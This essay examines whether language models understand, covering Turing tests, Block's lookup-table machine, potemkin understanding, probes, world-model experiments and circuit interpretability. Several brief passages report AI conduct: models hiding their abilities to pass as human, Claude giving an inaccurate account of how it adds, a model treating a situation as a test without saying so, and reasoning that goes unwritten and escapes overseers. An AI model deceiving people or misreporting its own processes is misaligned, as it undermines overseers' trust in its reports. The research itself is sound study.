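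Across 1,023 games in total, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 won 56% when instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When told little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human, they won 36% and 38%. GPT-4o got only the minimal instructions and won 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online workers. Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version that replaced GPT-4.5 with the newer GPT-5, which also won at least half its games.

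These win rates are a poor measure of understanding. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled after someone told it to use slang, but its understanding of English didn't improve. GPT-4o can summarise a contract or repair a program and ELIZA can't, yet interrogators identified the two as machines about equally often.

Few interrogators tested understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they often cited style, such as a typo, to justify their verdicts. Some correctly identified the human because that witness didn't know something they thought any AI would know. To pass, a current model has to hide some of what it can do. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone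 noticing. They think this matters for fraud and jobs, but question the test's value as a measure of intelligence.

Results depend on the set-up. *Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, then guessed which it was. They guessed correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

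Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-player test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training and because colloquial Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They asked the model to write its own instructions, and told it roughly how long each answer should be to match the human's. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is too few games to rule out that judges can do moderately better than chance. On the 23 occasions when a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, the judge was right twice, undecided 6 times and wrong 15 times.

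Segersven and Henttonen suggest treating the game as a test of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social group. People can fail such a test too. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns, but nobody would infer that they don't understand Finnish. In another study, on rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't discuss fear convincingly.

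### A machine that looks up every reply

Better judges might fix the problem of gullibility, but Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, raised a more basic one. He supposed that we could define a sensible reply without relying on a judge, and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all. He then described a machine that would have this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence. The program in Sloman's example, which stores an answer to every question the examiners will ask, is a version of this machine.

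People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a vast team of programmers recording every conversation in which the second speaker makes sense, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. It can go on like this for an hour, whatever the interrogator types. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

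He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until we find out how he does it.

Block accepted that a machine could be intelligent without working the way people do. If we got to know Martians, enjoyed their films and then discovered that their minds process information very differently from ours, it would be chauvinistic to conclude that they weren't intelligent. His argument needs only one clearly unintelligent way of producing sensible replies, since a single example would show that sensible replies are not enough for intelligence.

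An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself gives a rough calculation. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the objection is that the resources the table needs rise exponentially with the length of the conversation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that even a table as big as the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation.

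Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a counterexample need only be conceivable to refute such a claim. One could amend the claim to require the machine to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. But that is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted Block's main point.

Block's answer works against using a test to define intelligence, but most people who test a machine aren't looking for a definition. Shieber (2006) proposed that, given weak assumptions about what anyone could build, a pass is statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a machine that converses sensibly for an hour in our universe isn't using Block's table, and a language model is far too small to store a reply to everything people ask it. It could still rely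 on shortcuts that need less storage. Block imagined a machine that combined a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and thought it might do as well as most people, who tend to get bored and ramble during a long test.

Other critics point to conversations that nobody has tried. The programmers have to know in advance how long the test will last, so the table has no replies left if the interrogator keeps typing past the hour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Block pointed out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. The comparison isn't exact, because death ends a person's conversation without showing any limit to what the person could have said. Block agreed that with enough memory and no distractions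 people could probably go on indefinitely. But he argued that saying so requires talking about memory, motivation and the mechanisms that process language, which someone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour can't do.

For someone testing a real system, the untested cases matter more than the definition of understanding. A program that looks up falling times in a table scores well until the examiner asks for one the table doesn't contain.

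### Exams as tests of understanding

Researchers now rely less on conversation than on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. A benchmark is an operational criterion, because anyone can run it and check the score. Many benchmarks use questions from exams for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out what has to be true for such an exam to reveal understanding in a machine.

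"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a rule that sorts pieces of text into valid and invalid uses. Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as every definition of a haiku and every poem that someone might offer as one. An interpretation is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1}, where 1 marks a string as valid and 0 marks it as invalid. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that people might have, including *f*\* and the ways people misunderstand the concept. A keystone is a minimal set of strings *S* ⊆ *X* such that *f*\* is the only interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every string in *S*.

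For example, suppose that everyone either knows that a haiku's lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables or believes that they have 5, 8 and 5. Then one question is enough to tell who understands haikus, because only they will reject a poem with the second pattern. Real exams similarly rely on people's tendency to misunderstand things in a few regular ways.

Models may misunderstand in other ways. Let *F*ₗ be the set of their possible interpretations. A model might reject the poem in the exam but accept many others with eight syllables in the middle line. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. It occurs when *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* but *f* ≠ *f*\*. Keystones are a valid test for models if *F*ₗ contains nothing outside *F*ₕ.

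The leading example in "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" is GPT-4o's handling of an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. GPT-4o explains the scheme correctly, but when asked to complete a poem in it, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it recognises that the words don't rhyme.

To find out how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to apply them in three tasks. In classification, a model decided whether an example fitted the concept, such as whether a Reddit post showed the sunk cost fallacy. In generation, it produced an example that met certain constraints, such as a game with a given number of players, one of whom has a strictly dominant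 strategy. In editing, it changed an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting. The table gives the failure rates for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
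| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The classification scores are double the models' error rates. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. An overall score of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of these questions wrong.

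They also checked whether models agree with themselves. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate query the same model judged which it was. The score is again twice the error rate, so GPT-4o's 0.64 means it contradicted itself about a third of the time. o3-mini, a model trained to reason in steps, scored 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and marked their own answers. The overall score was 0.62, meaning about 31% of the marks were wrong, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

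One objection is that a definition is a weak keystone, since teachers usually want to see a student use a formula before they credit her with understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter keystone that also required some correct classifications, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues replied with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but people's scores on the same questions would be stronger evidence. Many economics students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one in an unfamiliar game. If so, some people also pass the keystone while misunderstanding the concept, and part of the gap between defining and applying isn't unique to models. The rhyming case is harder to explain this way, because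 almost anyone who can explain the ABAB scheme can also finish a simple verse.

The framework also treats every error as a misunderstanding. An interpretation that differs from *f*\* on a single string is wrong, so an English teacher who defines a sonnet perfectly but misreads one when tired would count as not understanding sonnets.

All seven models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current models. The general argument doesn't depend on the rates, because anyone who infers from a new model's exam results that it understands a subject still has to assume that it doesn't make kinds of errors the exam wasn't designed to detect.

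### Performance and competence

Psychologists describe slips by distinguishing performance from competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics can fail. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers assessing language models consider the first possibility but tend to overlook the second.

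They call this anthropocentric bias, and describe two kinds. The first is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else about the test may have caused it. For example, researchers can ask a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. A model may track grammar well but be bad at answering questions about it, as many fluent speakers are. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar case, in which a model without assistant training can't give its answer to a false-belief test in the required format but may still assign the right answer a higher probability.

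Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave a model a few examples first, it did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

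Sometimes a model needs more computation to find the right answer. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, then needed larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing it ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", and after more rounds it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which is right.

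Explaining failures this way risks excusing all of them. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of the grammar test suggests two checks. Removing the suspected obstacle should improve performance, and the obstacle should be unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers can disagree about the second check. Models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. That excuses the models only if keeping track of positions is a separate skill from reasoning by analogy.

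The same checks apply to GPT-4o's failed rhyme. The model may have made the mistake because it receives text as tokens and has no direct access to how words sound. Since rhyme depends on sound, this looks more like a gap in its understanding of rhyme than an excuse. Lack of access to sound would not explain an error in game theory.

The second kind of anthropocentric bias is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Suppose a network learns a general procedure for addition that no human uses. Millière and Rathkopf would count it as competent because it can add numbers it has never seen, whereas a stored table of sums could not. Block would presumably agree, given what he says about Martians. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against building human biology into the definition of an ability. If adding required neurons by definition, no experiment could provide evidence that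 a computer adds.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect scores from a network but ignore people's mistakes when they assess human competence. The opposite bias, anthropomorphism, is at least as common. When a model answers fluently, it is easy to assume that it understands as much as a person who gave the same answer would. In cases of potemkin understanding, that assumption is false.

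### How far a test result reaches

A good score supports a narrow prediction. If a model answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly, it should do about as well on another sample from the same source, as long as it hasn't seen the questions before. Mancoridis and colleagues note that nobody expects more than this from a program that detects disease in X-rays. We trust it on similar X-rays and don't say that it understands vision. People draw much broader conclusions from a language model's exam results, and each of those conclusions needs its own evidence.

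Behavioural tests can provide a lot of that evidence. A tester can ask the model to define a concept, apply it to new cases, correct a bad example and explain the correction, using questions that a system relying on shortcuts would probably get wrong. On an ability-based account, a model that keeps succeeding over a wide range of such tasks can be said to understand within that range, with roughly the confidence that Shieber's statistical proof allows. If the model consistently fails after the tester has removed the likely obstacles, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability.

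On a model-based account, the same results are only indirect evidence of understanding. Two systems can give identical answers on every test so far, even though one uses a general method and the other uses a patchwork of special cases that will eventually fail. More questions may expose the patchwork, but only if they are the right ones. Examining how each system computes its answers could reveal the difference sooner.

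## Judging understanding by what happens inside the model

A teacher can learn things from a pupil's working that the answers don't show. Researchers can examine a language model's working too, because the computer that runs the model stores every number in it, and they can read or change any of them. Finding out what the numbers mean is the hard part, and the field that attempts it is called mechanistic interpretability. Its results bear most directly on model-based accounts, but someone who cares only about abilities can also use them, since they may show where an ability will fail.

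### Reading information with a probe

Each neuron in a layer of a model produces a number. Researchers treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses the example of a network with only three neurons. If texts about cats produce average activity of (0.8, 0, 0.35), the direction for cats runs from zero to that point.

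A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from this activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the activity, **w** is a direction and *b* is a constant that sets the cut-off. A score above zero means the information is present. Suppose **w** is the cat direction and *b* is −0.5. Activity of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) then scores 0.36, so the probe detects a cat, while (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores −0.35, which is below the cut-off. In practice, a training procedure adjusts **w** and *b* until the score separates many labelled examples by label, and researchers then try the probe on new texts.

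What a probe detects depends on the examples used to build it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe meant to detect politicians may instead detect people, or politics, if the contrasting examples contain neither.

Even a probe that detects what it was designed to detect shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it. Similarly, mud on a car's tyres may reveal where the car has been, but the driver doesn't navigate by the mud. A network that predicts text well is bound to contain many such traces, because whatever helps prediction tends to correlate with the things in the world that the text is about.

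### Changing the activity and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the activity that carries it and see what happens to the output. They may suppress the activity (ablation) or strengthen it (steering).

Researchers first have to find the right thing to change, which is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to a widely held theory called superposition, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. One way to separate the features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network with many more units than the layer it copies. It learns to reproduce that layer's activity while keeping most of its own units at or near zero. Each unit then often responds to one recognisable thing.

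In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge appeared in the text or image. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

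That shows the feature can affect what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength, since a large enough change to any part of a model will have some effect. An intervention is better evidence when it has a specific result that researchers could have predicted. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a medical example. The prompt was about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active, along with features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts. When the experimenters suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite,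 a sign of the rival condition.

### The Othello experiment

Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 strongly influenced the debate over whether language models build world models, which are internal representations that preserve the structure of some part of the world and affect what the system does. Both used small networks trained for the purpose, so neither is direct evidence about current assistants.

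In Othello, players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square, because a disc can change colour several times during a game.

Li and colleagues trained a network only on such lists. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its predicted moves were nearly always legal. The researchers had left out of training every game that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. The network's moves were nearly always legal in those games too, so it wasn't repeating games it had memorised. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but more complex probes,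 which were small networks themselves, got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong.

A complex probe may compute the board itself from cruder information in the model, so its success leaves doubt about whether the model represents the board. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model. An expert can reconstruct the jet streams from the climate model's numbers, but no variable in it stands for a jet stream, and we wouldn't say that it understands them.

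Li and colleagues had a partial answer. They altered the network's activity so that it represented a black disc as white, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compared this to a crow that listens at a window to two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. You find seeds on its perch laid out like the board, and when you rearrange some of them, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

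Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues answered the remaining doubt by training linear probes to label pieces "mine" or "yours", from the view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". These probes read every square almost perfectly. The network had stored the board in a simple form, but not in the terms the earlier researchers had expected. A probe can therefore fail even when the network holds the information, because the researchers looked for it in the wrong terms.

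Some of the other evidence is weaker. The directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, so a plot of them looks like the board, but Li and colleagues saw a fainter version of this pattern even with probes trained on randomly scrambled moves. The network also did not always rely on its internal board, and seemed to switch to simpler rules of thumb near the end of a game, when few squares are left. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard repeated the work with larger and newer language models, and found that models of different designs arrived at very similar internal boards. But Othello is a small, closed world with no hidden information, and keeping track of a hospital ward or a war is much harder.

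### The taxi with an impossible map

The other experiment seemed to show the opposite. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly every turn it chose was legal. But when they reconstructed the street map its routes implied, the map was impossible. It had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and some journeys jumped over the streets in between. When they forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time, the network's performance fell sharply. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

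For two years this was a standard example of good performance without a world model. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's activity and recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from it. On ordinary journeys the network also placed the taxi correctly on that map. On forced detours, or when the destination was twice as far away as in training, the signal for the taxi's position was too weak. Noise built up among the signals for other junctions until one of them became stronger than the correct one, and the network made a turn that was impossible from the taxi's actual position.

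If that diagnosis is right, the network has a good map of Manhattan but loses track of its position, and Vafa and colleagues mistook this for a bad map. On an ability-based account, the network still doesn't understand how to get round Manhattan when there are roadworks, because it still gets lost. But the repair would be different, since more practice at keeping track of position might be enough, without teaching it the streets again.

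### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings of this kind into three tiers. They start from the common view that understanding consists of grasping connections, and ask what a network has connected.

A network has conceptual understanding when it connects the different appearances of one thing. For example, the phrase "the orange bridge in San Francisco", the Golden Gate Bridge's name in Japanese and a photograph of it in fog all activate one feature. A network has state-of-the-world understanding when it also connects features in ways that match the facts. For example, the bridge feature activates a feature for being in San Francisco, through weights learned in training. Facts about places and people mostly stay the same, while the Othello network had to update its facts after every move. A network has principled understanding, the highest tier, when it has a procedure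 that produces many facts instead of storing each one separately.

One objection to the lowest tier is that people can misapply a concept, whereas activity in a network just happens, so it is unclear whether Claude made an error when it called itself a bridge. Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that such activity can be an error. Training keeps the internal states that do something useful, much as natural selection kept hearts that pump blood, and this gives a state a function that it can fail to perform. But on this view, an identical network that came together by chance would have no such functions and so no concepts, which means that having concepts again requires the right causal history.

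Some simple procedures that work on any content fall between remembering facts and grasping a principle. One is the induction head, a pair of attention operations that completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" now appears again, one operation has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and the other finds that mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". The procedure works equally well on random strings. Researchers call a set of parts that carries out such a procedure a circuit. Beckmann and Queloz don't count this circuit as principled understanding, because it doesn't explain or unify any facts.

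### Addition on a clock

Their main example of principled understanding is a very small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used a cycle of 113, so 55 + 71, which is 126, wraps round to 13. They trained the network on part of the addition table and gave it no rules.

The network soon got every sum in the training set right but did badly on unseen sums, a pattern typical of memorising. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers had come across this kind of delayed jump, known as grokking, when one of them left a network training while on holiday. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, it happened only when training penalised large weights, a penalty that favours compact solutions over long lists of stored answers.

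They took the network apart to see what it had learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the angles *A* and *B* of the two numbers by formulas familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

Turning 55 steps and then another 71 goes past the starting point and stops at 13, so no separate step is needed to subtract 113. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is 1 for the right answer. Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added, and *k* is how fast the circle turns.

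On a slow circle, with *k* = 1, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. A circle that turns twice as fast separates neighbours better, but it also gives 0.998 to the answer 70, on the far side of the cycle. The slow circle gives 70 a score of almost −1, so the two scores for 70 nearly cancel when added. The network used five circles at different speeds, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them.

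Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the circuit developed by measuring, at many points in training, how well the network did with the circuit switched off and with everything else switched off. The circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums, and accuracy on unseen sums became perfect only as training removed the memorised sums. Test scores alone would have shown no progress for most of that time.

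A pocket calculator also contains a general procedure for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that an engineer put the procedure into the calculator, while the network found its own by compressing examples into a rule. But once the network is trained, both machines just apply a fixed procedure, so anyone who still sees a difference between them is relying on how each got its procedure. Beckmann and Queloz call the trained network's understanding "crystallized", and treat whether it can find a new principle while working on a problem as a separate question.

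Larger models contain general circuits too. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, uses the same 28 neurons for many kinds of addition. Asked which month is eight months after June, it converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February at a later layer. It does this with the same circles it uses for ordinary decimal arithmetic. The researchers had expected it to use a circle of twelve months, which other work had found in such models. Because the model uses one circuit for all these tasks, success at adding plain numbers is some evidence that it can also add months, weekdays and hours.

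### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, does addition less elegantly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of parts of the model, with 30 million features, and drew a graph of which features activated which as it reached the answer. They treated such graphs as hypotheses and tested them by intervening in the original model.

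When Claude adds 36 and 59, two processes run side by side. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This was nothing like the process they had found inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to get sums right. People can also be wrong about their own methods, but a pupil who describes carrying the 1 has usually done it.

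The last-digit feature, which reflects a memorised fact about two digits, was active in a wide range of text, including text with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, an observation had begun at minute 6 and such observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. The feature was also active in academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its volume 36 in 1995, and a model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

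### Many mechanisms, one answer

It is unclear whether this is understanding of addition or a collection of tricks. Cases like this led Queloz and Beckmann to revise their account in September 2026, in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They compare a language model to a jury that sits in relays. Every morning a new panel reads the notes on the table, adds its own and goes home. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, but the jury must give a single verdict at the end. The panels correspond to the model's layers and the notes to its features. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement polyphony, after the critic Mikhail Bakhtin, who used the word for the independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels.

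There is good evidence in small models that different parts of a model can do the same task. In GPT-2, when researchers suppress a part that copies a name from earlier in a sentence, other parts in later layers take over. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched the same model for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do a task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches found several circuits that had little in common, though they should have kept finding the same one if the ability had only one location.

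We usually assume that a person's various abilities depend on one understanding. If a colleague can explain how to add fractions, we expect her to be able to add them and to notice when someone else gets it wrong. In a language model, separate circuits may support explaining, doing and correcting, so success at one is much weaker evidence of success at the others. Claude can add and explain how to add, but it doesn't add by following its explanation. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it, which fits the same pattern. Mancoridis and colleagues called this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think the model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when writing the poem. We can't determine which interpretation is right from the model's answers alone.

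A mistake can therefore have several causes besides ignorance. The question may not activate a good circuit. The circuit may receive a garbled version of the problem, as the taxi network's map did. Other mechanisms may outweigh it, which Rai and colleagues (2025) found when models had to balance brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The model may also need to write out more steps before it answers.

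Good answers can mislead in the same way. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but partly by relying on actors' names, which were associated with good or bad reviews in the training data. Replacing one actor's name with another often reversed the model's classification.

Under the revision, if researchers find a sound circuit for a task but it stays idle in some cases, the model isn't necessarily guessing in those cases, because it may have another sound circuit. Nor does finding a crude shortcut show that the model lacks understanding. For example, Claude's estimate of "about 92" would be useless on its own as a way of adding, but combined with the last digit it gives the exact answer.

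One objection is that people are like this too. The brain also has several routes to the same result, and a classicist may translate Latin expertly but be unable to converse in it. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, and say only that human abilities go together reliably enough for the usual assumption to work. The contrast with language models is therefore a matter of degree, and it could shrink as models improve.

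### Sound circuitry in control of the answer

On their revised criterion, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. It understands a subject to the extent that this happens reliably over a stated range of cases.

Circuitry is sound, roughly, when its internal states match the parts of the subject that matter for the task and interact in ways that use that match. Soundness comes in degrees. The circuitry may be a group of components, none of which could do the task alone, and the group can vary from one occasion to the next. By this criterion, the taxi network has sound circuitry for Manhattan's streets but doesn't use it correctly on detours, and the models that failed at brackets had sound circuitry that didn't control their output.

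These distinctions matter to developers because each fault needs a different remedy. If the model lacks circuitry that does the task correctly, it probably needs more pretraining. If that circuitry exists but is inactive or overridden by other circuitry, a shorter round of later training may be enough. If the model needs more computation to work out the answer, developers can let it write more before it answers.

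But if a combination of shortcuts can count as understanding, it is harder to say what doesn't count. A large enough collection of special cases would also get most answers right. The criterion excludes such a collection only if it fails to match the structure of the subject, and how close the match must be is a matter of judgement. There is a reason to count Claude's method of addition as a match, since a close enough estimate and the last digit together determine the answer to any sum of two-digit numbers. By contrast, the actors' names in the film reviews have no bearing on whether a critic liked the film.

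Queloz and Beckmann designed the criterion to help people such as doctors decide when to trust a model, and they argue that such people need some concept of understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness or a body will say that the two have described reliable machinery and wrongly called it understanding. No measurement of circuits could answer that objection, but the objection doesn't make the criterion less useful to doctors.

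### What researchers still can't see

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even those graphs showed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The readable copy doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and what it misses appears in the graph as error terms that nobody can interpret. The researchers also chose the published cases from their successes, so these cases show that a mechanism exists but not how often a model uses it.

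Features are less consistent and less precise than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Attempts to use these maps for practical purposes such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

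The two best-known teams in the field have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and partial ones were needed more urgently. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much more than earlier Claude models. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it does.

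*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. One of those findings was that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. Lindsey regards such translations as promising but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

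Some researchers are more hopeful about reading networks directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was largely a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function, sometimes with related minor ones, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomed the essay but pointed out that the two figures don't measure the same thing. Even a complete list of what each neuron does wouldn't explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

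Nobody can yet check the revised criterion for a whole subject, such as medicine, in one of the largest current models. Queloz and Beckmann think evidence about one type of task will often be enough. Where there is no internal evidence, they suggest testing the model on unfamiliar cases, on rewordings that shouldn't alter its answer and on changes that should. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model without access to its internals, for example, has little other evidence to rely on.

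## Whether language models have beliefs

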